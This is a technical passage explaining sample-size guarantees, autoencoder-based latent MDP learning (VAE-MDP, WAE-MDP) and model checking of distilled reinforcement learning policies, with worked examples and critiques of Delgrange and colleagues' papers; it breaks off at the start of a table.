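The guarantee is *probably approximately correct* (PAC), meaning that the estimate is within ε of the quantity it estimates with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. For T independent values between 0 and 1, the probability that their average differs from its expected value by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2Tε²). With two losses to estimate, the total chance of failure is at most 4·exp(−2Tε²), so it is enough to have

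T ≥ ln(4/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, the values Delgrange and colleagues used, this is about 33,400 steps. The number doesn't depend on how many states or codes there are.

Guarantees on values need far more data, because the value bound multiplies sampling errors in the losses by up to (1 + γK_V)/(1 − γ). The requirement becomes

T ≥ ln(4/δ) · (1 + γK_V)² / (2ε²(1 − γ)²)

| Quantity | γ | ε | Steps |
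|---|---|---|---|
| The two losses | any | 0.01 | 33,400 |
| Value, K_V = 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 480,000 |
| Value, K_V = 1 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 53 million |
| Value, K_V = 1 | 0.999 | 0.05 | 5.3 billion |

The 0.05 covers only the sampling error. It is added to the bound computed from the estimated losses, and that bound may already be too large to be useful.

For discounted reachability, we need only the transition loss, and only an upper bound on it. This reduces the number of steps required at γ = 0.99 from 53 million to 10.4 million.

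Hoeffding's inequality also requires more samples than necessary when the loss is small, because it doesn't account for how little values between 0 and 1 can vary when their average is near 0. Suppose we want to show that the loss is below 0.001. By a Chernoff bound, if the loss were 0.001 or more, the average of 42,400 independent samples would be 0.0005 or less with probability at most 0.005. Hoeffding's inequality needs 10.6 million samples for the same conclusion. The Chernoff bound is therefore the better choice when γ is high, since only small losses give useful bounds in that case.

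Both inequalities require the model to be fixed before we collect the samples. If we estimate the loss on the training data, the result can be too low because the model has been fitted to those transitions. Choosing the model with the lowest estimate out of many also favours models whose estimates are low by chance. To correct for a choice among 100 models, we can divide δ by 100, which raises the number of steps required for the two losses from 33,400 to about 56,400. Alternatively, we can test the chosen model on fresh data.

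### Successive steps are not independent

Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent samples, but each step of a run starts where the previous one ended. Delgrange and colleagues address this in one sentence of the 2021 paper's appendix, arguing that because the process is ergodic, the transitions can "be considered to be drawn independently" from the stationary distribution "in the limit". Ergodicity ensures that the distribution of a single transition approaches the stationary one late in a run, but it doesn't make neighbouring transitions independent. The formula for the sample size also has no term for how quickly the dependence between transitions decays.

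That omission can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose a process spends half its time in each of two regions and switches with probability 1/10,000 per step. The latent MDP predicts perfectly in one region and is always wrong in the other, so the loss is about ½. A run of 33,400 steps stays in a single region with probability 3.5%, and the estimate is then 0 or 1, but the guarantee allows an error above 0.01 in only 0.5% of runs.

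If every episode lasts exactly 200 steps and starts from the reset state, the average errors of different episodes are independent, and we can apply Hoeffding's inequality to episodes instead of steps. Estimating the two losses then takes 33,400 episodes, or 6.7 million steps. This is a worst case, because it allows for the possibility that all the errors within an episode are the same.

The preprint *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) still applied Hoeffding's inequality to a single run "under stationarity". The published version (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes a set of transitions drawn from the stationary distribution. The proof is sound if the draws are independent, but we then need a way to obtain such draws. The paper cites algorithms by Lovász and Winkler and by Propp and Wilson that draw exact samples from a stationary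 distribution. Both were designed for chains with finitely many states, so they don't directly solve the problem for a continuous environment.

The published version also corrects the sample size for estimating how often the process resets, an estimate that the bound at the initial state requires. The preprint's proof wrongly treated exp(−2Tε²η²) as equal to exp(−2Tε²) · exp(η²), where η is a lower limit on the reset frequency.

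Even with the correction, the formula in Delgrange and colleagues requires at least 480 billion transitions for episodes of 200 steps, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.005. The formula also depends on the current estimates, so the user keeps sampling until the condition holds. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a sample size fixed in advance, so these repeated checks would need a further correction.

The weighted average from the previous section takes much less simulation to estimate. If we keep only the last transition of each randomly stopped run, the samples are independent. A margin of 0.05 on discounted reachability at the reset state then takes 10.4 million runs averaging 100 steps each, or about a billion steps. If the loss is small enough for the Chernoff calculation above, 42,400 runs, or 4.2 million steps, are enough to show that it is below 0.001. The gap at the reset state is then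 at most 0.099. This method needs only a simulator that can restart from the beginning.

### What the estimate measures

Suppose that a system moves along a track at constant speed and that each latent code covers a stretch, or cell, that takes ten steps to cross. Nothing is random. Nine out of ten steps end in the same cell and the tenth ends in the next one. The code doesn't record the position within the cell, so the latent MDP that matches these frequencies stays with probability 0.9 and moves on with probability 0.1. Its loss is

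0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.18

Suppose instead that the system leaves each cell at random, with probability 0.1 at every step. The same latent MDP is exact and its true loss is 0, but the estimate is still 0.18. In general, if the latent probabilities q match the observed frequencies, the estimate for a code and action is 1 minus the sum of the q². It measures how unpredictable the next code is given the current code and action, but it doesn't distinguish randomness in the environment from the effect of detail that the encoder discarded.

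In their 2021 experiments, Delgrange and colleagues measured transition losses between 0.2 and 0.6 for most models. They expect some loss to remain because the codes are coarser than the original states, so a deterministic step can stay within one code, as in the track example. They add that the true L_P will often be lower than the estimate, because only the estimate is sensitive to the entropy (the randomness) of the latent transition probabilities. But the two are equal in a deterministic environment, so the 0.18 in the first version of the example is a real prediction error. Four of their five tasks (CartPole, MountainCar, Acrobot and Pendulum) are deterministic in their standard versions, apart from the starting state, so most of the measured loss in those tasks must be real too.

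Even a well-trained model can have losses this large. On the track, a cell that takes nine steps to cross gives a loss of 0.2. At γ = 0.99, that loss gives a bound of 19.8 on a difference between probabilities, which is useless because such a difference can't exceed 1.

The 2025 estimates by Delgrange and colleagues are similar: 0.32 to 0.48 for an environment based on the video game Doom, and 0.48 to 0.78 for a grid world with moving adversaries. They then combined policies for single rooms into a controller for the whole map. In one Doom test, the latent models predicted a discounted success probability of 0.242, and the observed value was 0.234. In one grid-world test, the prediction was 0.43 and the observed value was 0.01. The predictions were better for Doom, which had the lower losses, but at γ = 0.99 the bounds guarantee nothing in either environment.

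### Why a low loss is not enough

If a cell takes n steps to cross, the frequency-matching model has a loss of 2(n − 1)/n². The table compares this loss with that of a model that never leaves the cell.

| Steps to cross a cell | Loss, matching frequencies | Loss, never leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Larger cells reduce the loss but give less information about where the system is. Recording the system ten times as often also reduces the loss, since a cell that took ten steps to cross now takes 100. This doesn't improve the guarantee, because γ has to rise from 0.9 to about 0.99 to cover the same length of time, and the bound γL_P/(1 − γ) rises from 1.6 to 1.9.

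More seriously, with ten steps per cell (the last column), the model that never moves has a lower loss than the one with the correct frequencies. The estimate adds up 1 − P̄, so the loss is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the most common next code. If the next cell is labelled as a goal and γ = 0.99, then on average over the ten positions in the current cell, the frequency-matching model's discounted probability of reaching the goal is off by 0.04, while the model that never moves gives 0 and is off by 0.95.

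A latent MDP can have a low loss and correct frequencies even if it barely distinguishes between states. For example, suppose a deterministic system fails once every 10,000 steps and then restarts, and its latent MDP has only two codes, "safe" and "failed". The transition loss is about 0.0002, so at γ = 0.99 the average gap in discounted failure probability is at most 0.020. This bound is nearly tight, since the actual average gap is 0.019. But the model gives every safe state the same discounted failure probability, 0.0098, while the true value one step before the failure is 0.99.

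We therefore need a second measure of whether the codes carry useful information. Delgrange and colleagues choose models by both their losses and the return that the distilled policy earns in the real environment. The return would probably expose the two-code model in a task such as CartPole, because its policy would have to act the same way in every safe state. It would not expose a code that merges a dangerous state with a harmless one if the policy acts the same way in both.

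## Training a discrete latent model with an autoencoder

Delgrange and colleagues use an *autoencoder* to train for both accurate predictions and informative codes. An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks, an encoder that compresses an input to a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the input from that code. Good reconstruction requires codes that carry information about the state. A second part of the training objective penalizes the latent MDP for predicting the next code badly.

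The same researchers published two designs, the variational VAE-MDP in 2022 (the preprint dates from 2021) and the Wasserstein WAE-MDP in 2023.

### The training data and the learned parts

Training starts from a finished policy, usually a large neural network. The policy runs in the real environment, and every step adds a transition (s, a, r, s′) to a buffer of up to a million transitions. After 10,000 steps the autoencoder starts to train on batches of 128 stored transitions, one batch for every 16 new steps. Both designs learn these parts together:

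- an encoder φ, which turns a real state s into a code z
- a decoder G, which turns a code back into a real state
- the latent MDP's rewards R̄ and transition probabilities P̄
- the *distilled policy* π̄, which picks actions from codes
- for continuous actions, an encoder for actions and the embedding function ψ

A model checker does not need the decoder, but it lets an engineer look up a typical real state for any code.

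In WAE-MDP, the process stays in the reset state for a random number of extra steps, three on average, before a new episode begins. The randomness keeps the process from being strictly periodic when all episodes have the same length.

### The likelihood objective

VAE-MDP treats the latent MDP as a generator of runs. The distilled policy produces a sequence of codes in the latent MDP, and the decoder turns these codes into states. Training adjusts the parameters to make the recorded runs of the original policy as probable as possible. The exact probability of a run is a sum over every sequence of codes that might have produced it, and with 512 codes and 200 steps there are about 10⁵⁴² sequences.

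Variational autoencoders avoid this sum by letting the encoder propose the codes. The result is a lower bound on the log-probability, the *evidence lower bound*. Maximizing it is the same as minimizing the sum of two terms, the *distortion* and the *rate*. For discrete actions, they are

Distortion = −E[ log G(s′ | z′) + log π̄(a | z) + log R̄(r | z, a) ]  
Rate = E[ KL( φ(· | s′) ‖ P̄(· | z) ) ]

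Here z and z′ are the codes of s and s′, and P̄(· | z) is the latent MDP's distribution over next codes under the distilled policy. During training, G, R̄ and φ also produce distributions instead of single values. KL(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over outcomes x drawn from p.

The distortion is high if the codes carry little information about the next state, the action and the reward, and the rate is high if the latent MDP predicts the next code badly. If each state has a single code, the rate is the average of −ln P̄(z′ | z). In the previous section's example, where the latent MDP gave the observed next codes probabilities of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2, the rate is (0.36 + 0.11 + 1.61)/3 = 0.69, and the estimated transition loss is 0.40.

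The logarithm changes which model scores best. In the track example with ten steps per cell, the model that never leaves its cell had the lowest estimated transition loss, but its rate is infinite because it gives probability 0 to steps that occur. The rate is lowest, at 0.33, when the model leaves its cell with the correct probability of 0.1. For a given encoder, likelihood training therefore favours models that match the observed frequencies, which a model checker needs to compute how soon the process reaches a goal or a failure.

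### Label bits and learned bits

Both designs use binary codes, which keep the network small. A 13-bit code needs only 13 outputs, instead of one for each of its 8,192 possible values. As in the CartPole model from the first section, some of the bits copy the labels and the encoder sets the rest. The table shows the sizes in the WAE-MDP experiments, with the reset marker counted as a label.

| Task | Codes | Label bits | Learned bits | Latent actions |
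|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 7 | 7 | 3 |

In Acrobot, where a two-link arm has to swing its tip up to a target height, the labels cover the specification and also record the quadrant of each joint's angle and the direction in which each joint turns. Delgrange and colleagues therefore designed more than half of this code by hand, and the encoder only divides each combination of labels into at most 32 parts. A task without such detailed labels would probably need more learned bits.

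### Gradients through discrete codes

Gradient descent needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's weights. A bit that is either 0 or 1 provides no useful derivative, because a small change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged. VAE-MDP replaces each bit during training with a number between 0 and 1:

relaxed bit = σ( (α + x) / λ )

Here α is the network's output, x is random noise from a logistic distribution, σ(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)), and λ is a *temperature*. As λ approaches 0, the relaxed bit becomes an ordinary random bit that equals 1 with probability σ(α). For example, α = 1 and x = −0.5 give a relaxed bit of 0.68 at λ = 2/3 and 0.993 at λ = 0.1. For latent actions, the *Gumbel-softmax* method similarly adds noise to each action's score and takes a softmax at some temperature instead of choosing the highest score.

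VAE-MDP starts with a temperature of 2/3 for the encoder and 1/2 for the latent transitions, and lowers both during training. With the published settings, the encoder's temperature is still 0.45 after 400,000 steps, so its relaxed bits still take values between 0 and 1. The model checker needs bits that are exactly 0 or 1, so it checks a somewhat different model from the one trained.

WAE-MDP's encoder is deterministic. It computes one number per learned bit and sets the bit to 1 if the number is positive. During training, a smooth function replaces this threshold so that gradients can pass through.

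### Distilling the policy

The bounds apply only to a policy that acts on codes, so both designs have to turn the original policy into one. VAE-MDP does this with the term log π̄(a | z), which rewards the distilled policy for giving high probability to the original policy's actions.

The distilled policy must treat all states with the same code alike. Suppose the original policy pushes left in 80% of the visits to a code and right in the other 20%, depending on the exact angle of the pole. The best imitation pushes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2 in every state with this code, so it disagrees with the original policy in 32% of the visits. A finer code could separate the two groups of states.

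Such errors can also take the distilled policy into states that the original policy never visits, where neither the policy nor the encoder was trained. Delgrange and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to train the original policy from random starting states, so that it can recover from a wider range of situations. The other is to collect data with a mixture of the two policies, in which the distilled policy chooses half of the actions at first and gradually fewer. The VAE-MDP experiments used both remedies for Acrobot and Pendulum. In the WAE-MDP experiments, only Pendulum needed the mixture.

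### Collapse to a few codes

The sum of distortion and rate has a bad local minimum in which every state gets the same code. The latent MDP then predicts the next code perfectly, so the rate is 0, but the distortion is high because the decoder can only produce one typical state. Training can get stuck there because early on the decoder cannot yet make use of different codes, so using more of them would raise the rate without lowering the distortion much. This failure is called *posterior collapse*. In CartPole, plain VAE-MDP training ended with a single code for all states.

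VAE-MDP uses three countermeasures. Two of them change the objective to

distortion + β · rate − α · H

where H is the entropy of the codes over all visits, which is highest if all codes are equally common. (This α is a weight, unrelated to the network output above.) Training starts with β = 0, so that unpredictable codes cost nothing, and with α = 10. It then moves β towards 1 and α towards 0 to recover the original objective, a procedure called *annealing*.

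In CartPole, this first produced a different failure, in which the encoder set each learned bit at random, regardless of the state. This makes all codes equally common, just as spreading the states evenly over them would. The encoder's entropy for a given state rose to about 4.2 (using natural logarithms), the value for six fair coin tosses, so the learned bits carried no information about the state. This phase lasted until around step 400,000.

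Delgrange and colleagues attribute the escape to the growing weight β on the rate. But with the published settings, β passes 0.99 at about step 100,000, while the weight α on the entropy bonus falls to 0.2 only at about step 400,000. The fading entropy bonus therefore seems the more likely cause.

The third countermeasure is *prioritized replay*, which draws some stored transitions more often than others. For CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot, a transition's priority is inversely proportional to how often its code has occurred. If one code accounts for 99% of visits and another for 1%, their priorities differ by a factor of 99. VAE-MDP reduces this difference by raising priorities to a power of about 1/3, so a transition with the rare code is about 4.6 times as likely to be drawn. For Pendulum and LunarLander, transitions with high loss get higher priority. With uniform replay, the codes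 collapsed to a few states in all five tasks.

These measures work, but they slow training and add settings to tune. Prioritized replay also changes the distribution over which training averages its losses. VAE-MDP corrects for this with weights, partly at first and fully by the end of training.

### Why the likelihood is only a proxy for the bounds

The bounds depend on the reward loss L_R and the transition loss L_P. In the likelihood objective, the log-probability of the observed rewards is related to L_R, and the rate is related to L_P. If each state has one code and the distilled policy takes one action per code, the rate is at least the estimated transition loss, because −ln p is at least 1 − p for every probability p. A low rate would then guarantee a low transition loss.

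Training minimizes the sum of distortion and rate, so a change that lowers the distortion by 1 and raises the rate by 0.5 counts as an improvement, even though it may make the bound worse. Minimizing the rate alone would not help either, because it leads to collapse.

The objective also averages over the states that the original policy visits, but the bounds concern the distilled policy. The encoder is random during training, while the bounds need a single code per state. The likelihood also does not prevent two states with very different values from sharing a code. Delgrange and colleagues found KL to be a good proxy in practice, but they acknowledge that optimizing the objective does not necessarily provide the guarantees, which come from measuring the losses after training.

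### The Wasserstein objective

WAE-MDP includes the losses themselves in the objective. The objective starts from the Wasserstein distance between two distributions over transitions (s, a, r, s′). One comes from the original policy in the real environment, and the other comes from decoding the transitions of the distilled policy in the latent MDP. The distance between two transitions is the sum of the distances between their states, actions, rewards and next states.

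A theorem about autoencoders with deterministic decoders simplifies this distance. It equals the lowest average reconstruction error of any encoder whose codes and latent actions occur as often as they do in the latent model. WAE-MDP does not enforce equal frequencies exactly but penalizes the difference. The objective to minimize is

E[ d(s, G(z)) + d(a, ψ(z, ā)) + d(s′, G(z′)) ] + L_R + β · ( W_ξ + L_P )

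where ā is the latent action that encodes a.

The expectation is the reconstruction error for the state, the action and the next state. L_R is the reward loss. L_P, the *transition regularizer*, is the transition loss. W_ξ, the *steady-state regularizer*, compares how often codes and latent actions occur in encoded real data and in the latent model. To derive the two regularizers, Delgrange and colleagues place a mixed distribution between the encoded data and the latent model:

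| Distribution | Current code and action | Next code |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | Real step | Same real step |
| Mixed | Real step | Latent MDP |
| Latent | Latent model | Latent MDP |

The encoded and mixed distributions differ only in the next code, so the distance between them is at most L_P. The distance between the mixed and latent distributions is W_ξ. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the encoded and latent distributions is at most L_P + W_ξ.

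Training distils the policy by minimizing W_ξ. If the original policy pushes left in 80% of the visits to a code and the distilled policy in only 50%, the mixed and latent distributions differ, so W_ξ is positive.

W_ξ also prevents collapse. In theory, the latent model's codes should follow its stationary distribution, but in the implementation a network generates the label bits and fair coin tosses set the rest. To match the coin tosses, the encoder has to set each learned bit to 1 in about half of all visits. If it gave every CartPole state the same six learned bits, the average distance to the coin-toss codes would be about 1.7, which the CartPole objective multiplies by 75. VAE-MDP's plain objective has no such penalty, because the rate compares each code only with the prediction for that code.

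Codes that are used equally often represent rare hazards poorly. If CartPole's learned bits divide the visits into 64 equal parts, a hazard that occurs in one visit in 10,000 and has no label makes up at most 0.64% of the visits to its code, so the latent MDP's predictions for that code describe harmless states almost entirely. A hazard this rare needs its own label to get its own code.

L_R and L_P in the objective are exactly the losses in the bounds if the distilled policy generates the training data. During distillation, however, the original policy generates the data, so the losses match only as closely as the two policies' behaviour does.

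Unlike maximizing the likelihood, minimizing L_P directly in a deterministic environment favours a latent MDP that puts all its probability on one next code, like the track model that never leaves its cell. The other terms do not prevent this. The reconstruction error does not involve the latent transition probabilities, and both distributions in W_ξ draw their next codes from those probabilities. The effect is weaker if the network that estimates L_P cannot distinguish the states within a cell, since the network then mostly compares frequencies. But most of the test tasks are deterministic, so anyone using such a model should check how quickly it moves between codes as well as its loss.

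### Two critic networks

Training cannot compute W_ξ and L_P exactly, because both are Wasserstein distances between distributions known only through samples. WAE-MDP uses an equivalent definition of the Wasserstein distance, which compares a function's average under one distribution with its average under the other. The Wasserstein distance is the largest such difference over all functions whose output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between inputs.

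In the example with upright at 0, leaning at 1 and fallen at 2, f can be the position. Its average is 0.4 under P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and 0.6 under Q = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The difference of 0.2 is the Wasserstein distance given in the first section.

WAE-MDP trains a neural network, called a *critic*, as the function f for each regularizer. The steady-state critic takes a code, a latent action and a next code as input. The transition critic also takes the real state and action, so it can use a different f for each state. L_P requires this because it averages a separate distance for each state. In the deterministic left-right environment from the previous section, a critic without access to the real state would estimate an error of 0 instead of ½.

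To keep f from changing too fast, a *gradient penalty* pushes the slope of each critic towards 1 at random points between the samples. The Euclidean distance between different binary codes is at least 1, so the resulting loss is never smaller than the total-variation loss in the bounds.

One round of training works as follows:

1. Draw 128 transitions from the buffer and encode them.
2. For each encoded state and action, draw a next code from the latent MDP.
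3. Draw 128 separate transitions from the latent model, using the distilled policy.
4. Update both critics to increase their estimates of W_ξ and L_P, minus the gradient penalty.
5. In every m-th round, also update the encoder, decoder, latent MDP and distilled policy to reduce the whole objective.

The value of m is between 5 and 20, depending on the task, so the critics get several updates for each model update. A critic that has not reached the largest possible difference underestimates the distance. The values from training are therefore not upper bounds, and WAE-MDP's losses also need a separate estimate after training.

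### Independent bits and wrong successors

VAE-MDP has another weakness, which Delgrange and colleagues illustrate with a four-state chain. Each state has a three-bit code in which the first bit means "goal", the second means "unsafe", and the third is learned. From the start state, 000, the chain moves to the goal, 100, with probability ½ and to each of two unsafe states, 010 and 011, with probability ¼.

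VAE-MDP's transition network gives each bit its own probability and draws the bits independently. The best it can do is to get each bit right on its own, with probabilities of ½, ½ and ¼ for a 1. Multiplying them gives these probabilities for the next code:

| Next code | Meaning | True probability | Independent bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Start | 0 | 3/16 |
| 100 | Goal | 1/2 | 3/16 |
| 010 | Unsafe | 1/4 | 3/16 |
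| 011 | Unsafe | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 110 or 111 | Goal and unsafe | 0 | 1/4 |
| 001 or 101 | No such state | 0 | 1/8 |

Every bit has the correct probability, but 9/16 of the probability goes to codes that can never come next. The total variation distance from the true distribution is also 9/16. A model checker would report a one-in-four chance of reaching a state that is both the goal and unsafe, although no such state exists.

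VAE-MDP works around this after training by running the environment for another 200,000 steps and counting the transitions between codes. That averages about 195 steps per code-action pair for CartPole, which has 512 codes and two actions, and about eight for Acrobot, which has 8,192 codes and three actions. Many pairs never occur, so the others get more steps, but the counts for rare codes remain unreliable.

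WAE-MDP makes the bits depend on each other, by predicting them in order:

P(b₁, b₂, b₃) = P(b₁) · P(b₂ | b₁) · P(b₃ | b₁, b₂)

In the example, the first bit is 1 with probability ½. If it is 1, the second and third bits are 0, which gives 100 with probability ½. If it is 0, the second bit is 1 and the third is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which gives 010 and 011 with probability ¼ each. All the other codes have probability 0, so this *autoregressive* model is exact.

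Storing these conditional probabilities in a table would take 511 numbers for every combination of a nine-bit code and an action. WAE-MDP instead uses one network with some connections removed, so that the output for each bit of the next code depends only on the current code, the action and the earlier bits. The latent MDP's transition probabilities then don't have to be estimated by counting transitions after training.

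### Results on five control tasks

Delgrange and colleagues compared the two designs on CartPole, Acrobot, Pendulum, LunarLander and MountainCar. They first trained neural-network policies, using DQN for tasks with discrete actions and SAC for those with continuous actions. They then trained each design five times per task with different random seeds and measured the distilled policy's return over 30 episodes in the real environment.

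Both designs eventually recovered the original policy's return, and WAE-MDP's distilled policies sometimes exceeded it. Measured in training steps, WAE-MDP was up to ten times faster, and VAE-MDP sometimes needed the whole training budget. In CartPole, the WAE-MDP model that Delgrange and colleagues later verified came from step 120,000, when VAE-MDP's learned bits were still random. The verified models for the other tasks came from steps 232,000 to 430,000. WAE-MDP also has to train two critics, so the saving in computing time may be smaller.

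When the distilled policies performed similarly, WAE-MDP's estimated losses were close to or lower than VAE-MDP's. VAE-MDP did better with the counted transition probabilities than with those from its own network, as the four-state example would suggest.

WAE-MDP needs tuning, though it doesn't need prioritized replay or annealing of its objective. Delgrange and colleagues searched over 16 settings, including the network size, the temperatures and the regularizer weights. The best encoder temperature was usually 2/3, but the best weights and the best temperature for the latent transitions differed between tasks. For example, the best weight on W_ξ ranged from 10 for Acrobot to 100 for MountainCar and LunarLander.

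These are small problems, with at most eight numbers per state and two per action. Delgrange and colleagues report that policies that are very sensitive to noise, as in robotics simulations, are laborious to distil. Such a policy may choose very different actions in two nearly identical states, and if those states share a code, the distilled policy cannot reproduce the difference. They see a failed distillation as a sign that the original policy isn't robust. That is plausible, but a code with too few bits would cause the same failure, so the failure alone doesn't show which is the cause. With camera images, the distance between images might also need adjusting to keep it from dominating the objective.

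### Later designs

*Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) removed the distillation step. Its method alternates between improving a policy on the codes with DQN and improving the latent model. DQN trains a network to predict the return of each action and mostly takes the action with the highest predicted return. Since the policy works on codes from the start, there is no original policy to imitate and no mismatch between the states that two policies visit. The disadvantage is that the policy keeps changing while the latent model learns to predict its effects.

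This paper is an early version of the work in the previous section on combining policies for single rooms. These policies are useful because plain DQN never learned to reach the target on the full map, even with extra rewards to guide it.

The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two further extensions. WAE-PCN, from 2023, combines the Wasserstein autoencoder with a method for tasks that have several competing rewards. OT-MDP, which Röpke and colleagues introduced in 2025, generalizes the objective to other ways of measuring the distance between real and latent runs, and gives conditions on this distance under which the learned model is bisimilar to the original. The survey presents OT-MDP as a model for planning, for example with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible future actions in the latent model.

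## Model checking the latent model and carrying the result back

After training, we have a finite latent MDP, a distilled policy that acts on its codes, and the labels of every code. These are all a model checker needs to compute the probability of failure in the latent MDP. The transition loss limits how far this probability can be from the real one.

### The properties

A run satisfies a *reachability* property if it ever visits a state with a given label. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an electric taxi that should not run out of battery. In this example, the value of a state is the lowest probability of an empty battery that any policy can achieve from there. A distilled policy already fixes the choice of actions, so checking it requires no minimization and gives a single probability for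 each code.

*Constrained reachability* is written C U T, read "C until T". A run satisfies this formula if it reaches a state labelled T and passes only through states labelled C before that. For example, ¬unsafe U goal, where ¬ means "not", is true of a run that reaches the goal without passing through an unsafe state first.

A *time-to-failure* property is true of a run in which the policy fails before the episode ends. Delgrange and colleagues checked one such property for each of their five WAE-MDP tasks, using the reset label to mark the end of an episode:

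| Task | Formula | True of a run if |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | ¬reset U unsafe | the cart or pole becomes unsafe before the episode ends |
| MountainCar, Acrobot | ¬goal U reset | the episode ends before the goal is reached |
| LunarLander | ¬safe landing U reset | the episode ends before the craft is on the ground with its motors off |
| Pendulum | eventually (¬safe, then reset) | the episode ends with the pendulum outside the safe region |

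The check has to start just after a reset, because in the reset state the CartPole formula is immediately false and the MountainCar formula is immediately true.

A model checker can only find failures that the labels describe. Both papers by Delgrange and colleagues define CartPole's unsafe positions and angles without an absolute value. If the code does the same, a pole that falls to one side never counts as unsafe, and the check misses about half of the failures. The WAE-MDP paper also puts MountainCar's target beyond position 1.5, although the standard track ends at 0.6. This is probably a misprint, since the VAE-MDP paper gives ½. For LunarLander, the main text describes the property as reaching an unsafe position or angle, but the appendix's formula defines a different event.

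### Value iteration

Let x(z) be the discounted probability of satisfying C U T from the code z. It solves these equations:

x(z) = 1 if z has the label T  
x(z) = 0 if z has neither label  
x(z) = γ · Σ over z′ of P̄(z′ | z) · x(z′) otherwise

*Value iteration* solves them by repeated substitution:

1. Average the latent transition probabilities over the actions that the policy picks in each code. This gives P̄(z′ | z), the transition table of a Markov chain.
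2. Set x to 1 for codes with the label T and to 0 for all others.
3. Recompute the right-hand side of the third equation for every code it applies to.
4. Repeat step 3 until the values are accurate enough.

Suppose a small model of CartPole has four codes: upright, leaning, unsafe and reset. From upright, the process stays upright with probability 0.95, starts leaning with probability 0.04 and resets with probability 0.01. From leaning, it returns to upright with probability 0.8, keeps leaning with probability 0.1 and becomes unsafe with probability 0.1. For the property ¬reset U unsafe at γ = 0.99, the unsafe code always has the value 1 and the reset code 0. The other two change as follows:

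| Round | Upright | Leaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.109 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.113 |
| 100 | 0.160 | 0.250 |
| Limit | 0.176 | 0.265 |

After n rounds, x(z) is the discounted probability of reaching the target within n steps. The values therefore approach the limit from below and fall short of it by at most γⁿ. At γ = 0.99, an accuracy of one in a million takes at most 1,375 rounds. For LunarLander's dense table of 16,384 codes, those rounds take about 370 billion multiplications, which a modern computer can do in minutes.

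Delgrange and colleagues wrote their own value-iteration program, which works with the latent MDP's neural networks. Model checkers also use value iteration to find the best or worst policy, by taking the maximum or minimum over actions in step 3 instead of the policy's average. On a latent MDP, this would compute values for policies that the transition loss doesn't cover.

### Richer specifications

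Delgrange and colleagues checked only reachability, on the grounds that model checkers reduce most other specifications to it. There are two standard reductions.

The first is for nested specifications in logics such as PCTL, where one probability statement contains another, as in "with probability at least 0.95, the process reaches a state from which the probability of failure is below 0.01". The model checker computes the failure probability for every code, gives a new label to the codes where it is below 0.01, and then computes the probability of reaching a code with that label.

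Such a result is harder to carry back to the target process than a plain reachability result, because the bounds assume that a state and its code have the same labels. If the failure probability is 0.009 from a code but 0.011 from one of the states it represents, the new label is right for the code but wrong for that state.

The other reduction handles specifications about the order of events, which engineers often write in linear temporal logic (LTL). The model checker translates the formula into an *automaton*, a small machine that reads the labels of a run one by one and records in its state what matters for the specification. It then builds a *product*, whose states are pairs of a code and an automaton state, and computes the probability of reaching certain pairs.

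The Pendulum property needs only one bit of memory, which records whether the previous state was outside the safe region. A run satisfies the property if it reaches the reset code while this bit is 1. The product has 16,384 states instead of 8,192, and its table has only twice as many nonzero entries because the labels determine the bit's next value.

The automaton doesn't increase the transition loss. A state and its code have the same labels, so the automaton moves the same way in both processes, and the prediction error in each state is unchanged. The reachability bound therefore also holds for the product, provided that the policy doesn't depend on the automaton's state and the automaton restarts at every reset. Without the restart, the automaton could stay in its final state forever after the process first reaches the goal, and the long-run average would then exclude the steps before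 the goal.

Some LTL formulas, such as "the process never stops returning to the charging station", describe infinite runs. For these, the model checker finds groups of product states that the process cannot leave and in which it satisfies the formula, then computes the probability of reaching such a group.

This method is fragile for learned models. A network that gives every transition a small positive probability turns the latent MDP into one inescapable group of states, so every failure code eventually occurs with probability 1, even if the real process never fails. Delgrange and colleagues point to discounted versions of these specifications, for which the bisimulation metric does bound the difference between the latent and real processes.

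### Results for the five tasks

Delgrange and colleagues checked one model per task, chosen for its return and its losses, at γ = 0.99:

| Task | Latent states | Latent actions | Reward loss | Transition loss | Value gap | Probability of failure (discounted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.400 | 3.71 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 2 | 0.014 | 0.382 | 2.84 | 0 |
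| Acrobot | 8,192 | 3 | 0.035 | 0.649 | 2.22 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 3 | 0.021 | 0.131 | 0.04 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 3 | 0.027 | 0.540 | 4.33 | 0.035 |

The losses are the sample-based upper estimates described earlier. The value gap is the difference between the policy's average discounted return over runs from the initial state in the real environment and its computed return in the latent MDP. The last column is the result of value iteration in the latent MDP.

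### What the bound gives

The bound on the average gap in discounted reachability is γL_P/(1 − γ), which is 99 times the transition loss at γ = 0.99. Delgrange and colleagues don't print the resulting numbers, but they follow directly from the published losses:

| Task | Bound on the average gap | Loss compared with what a bound of 0.05 needs |
|---|---|---|
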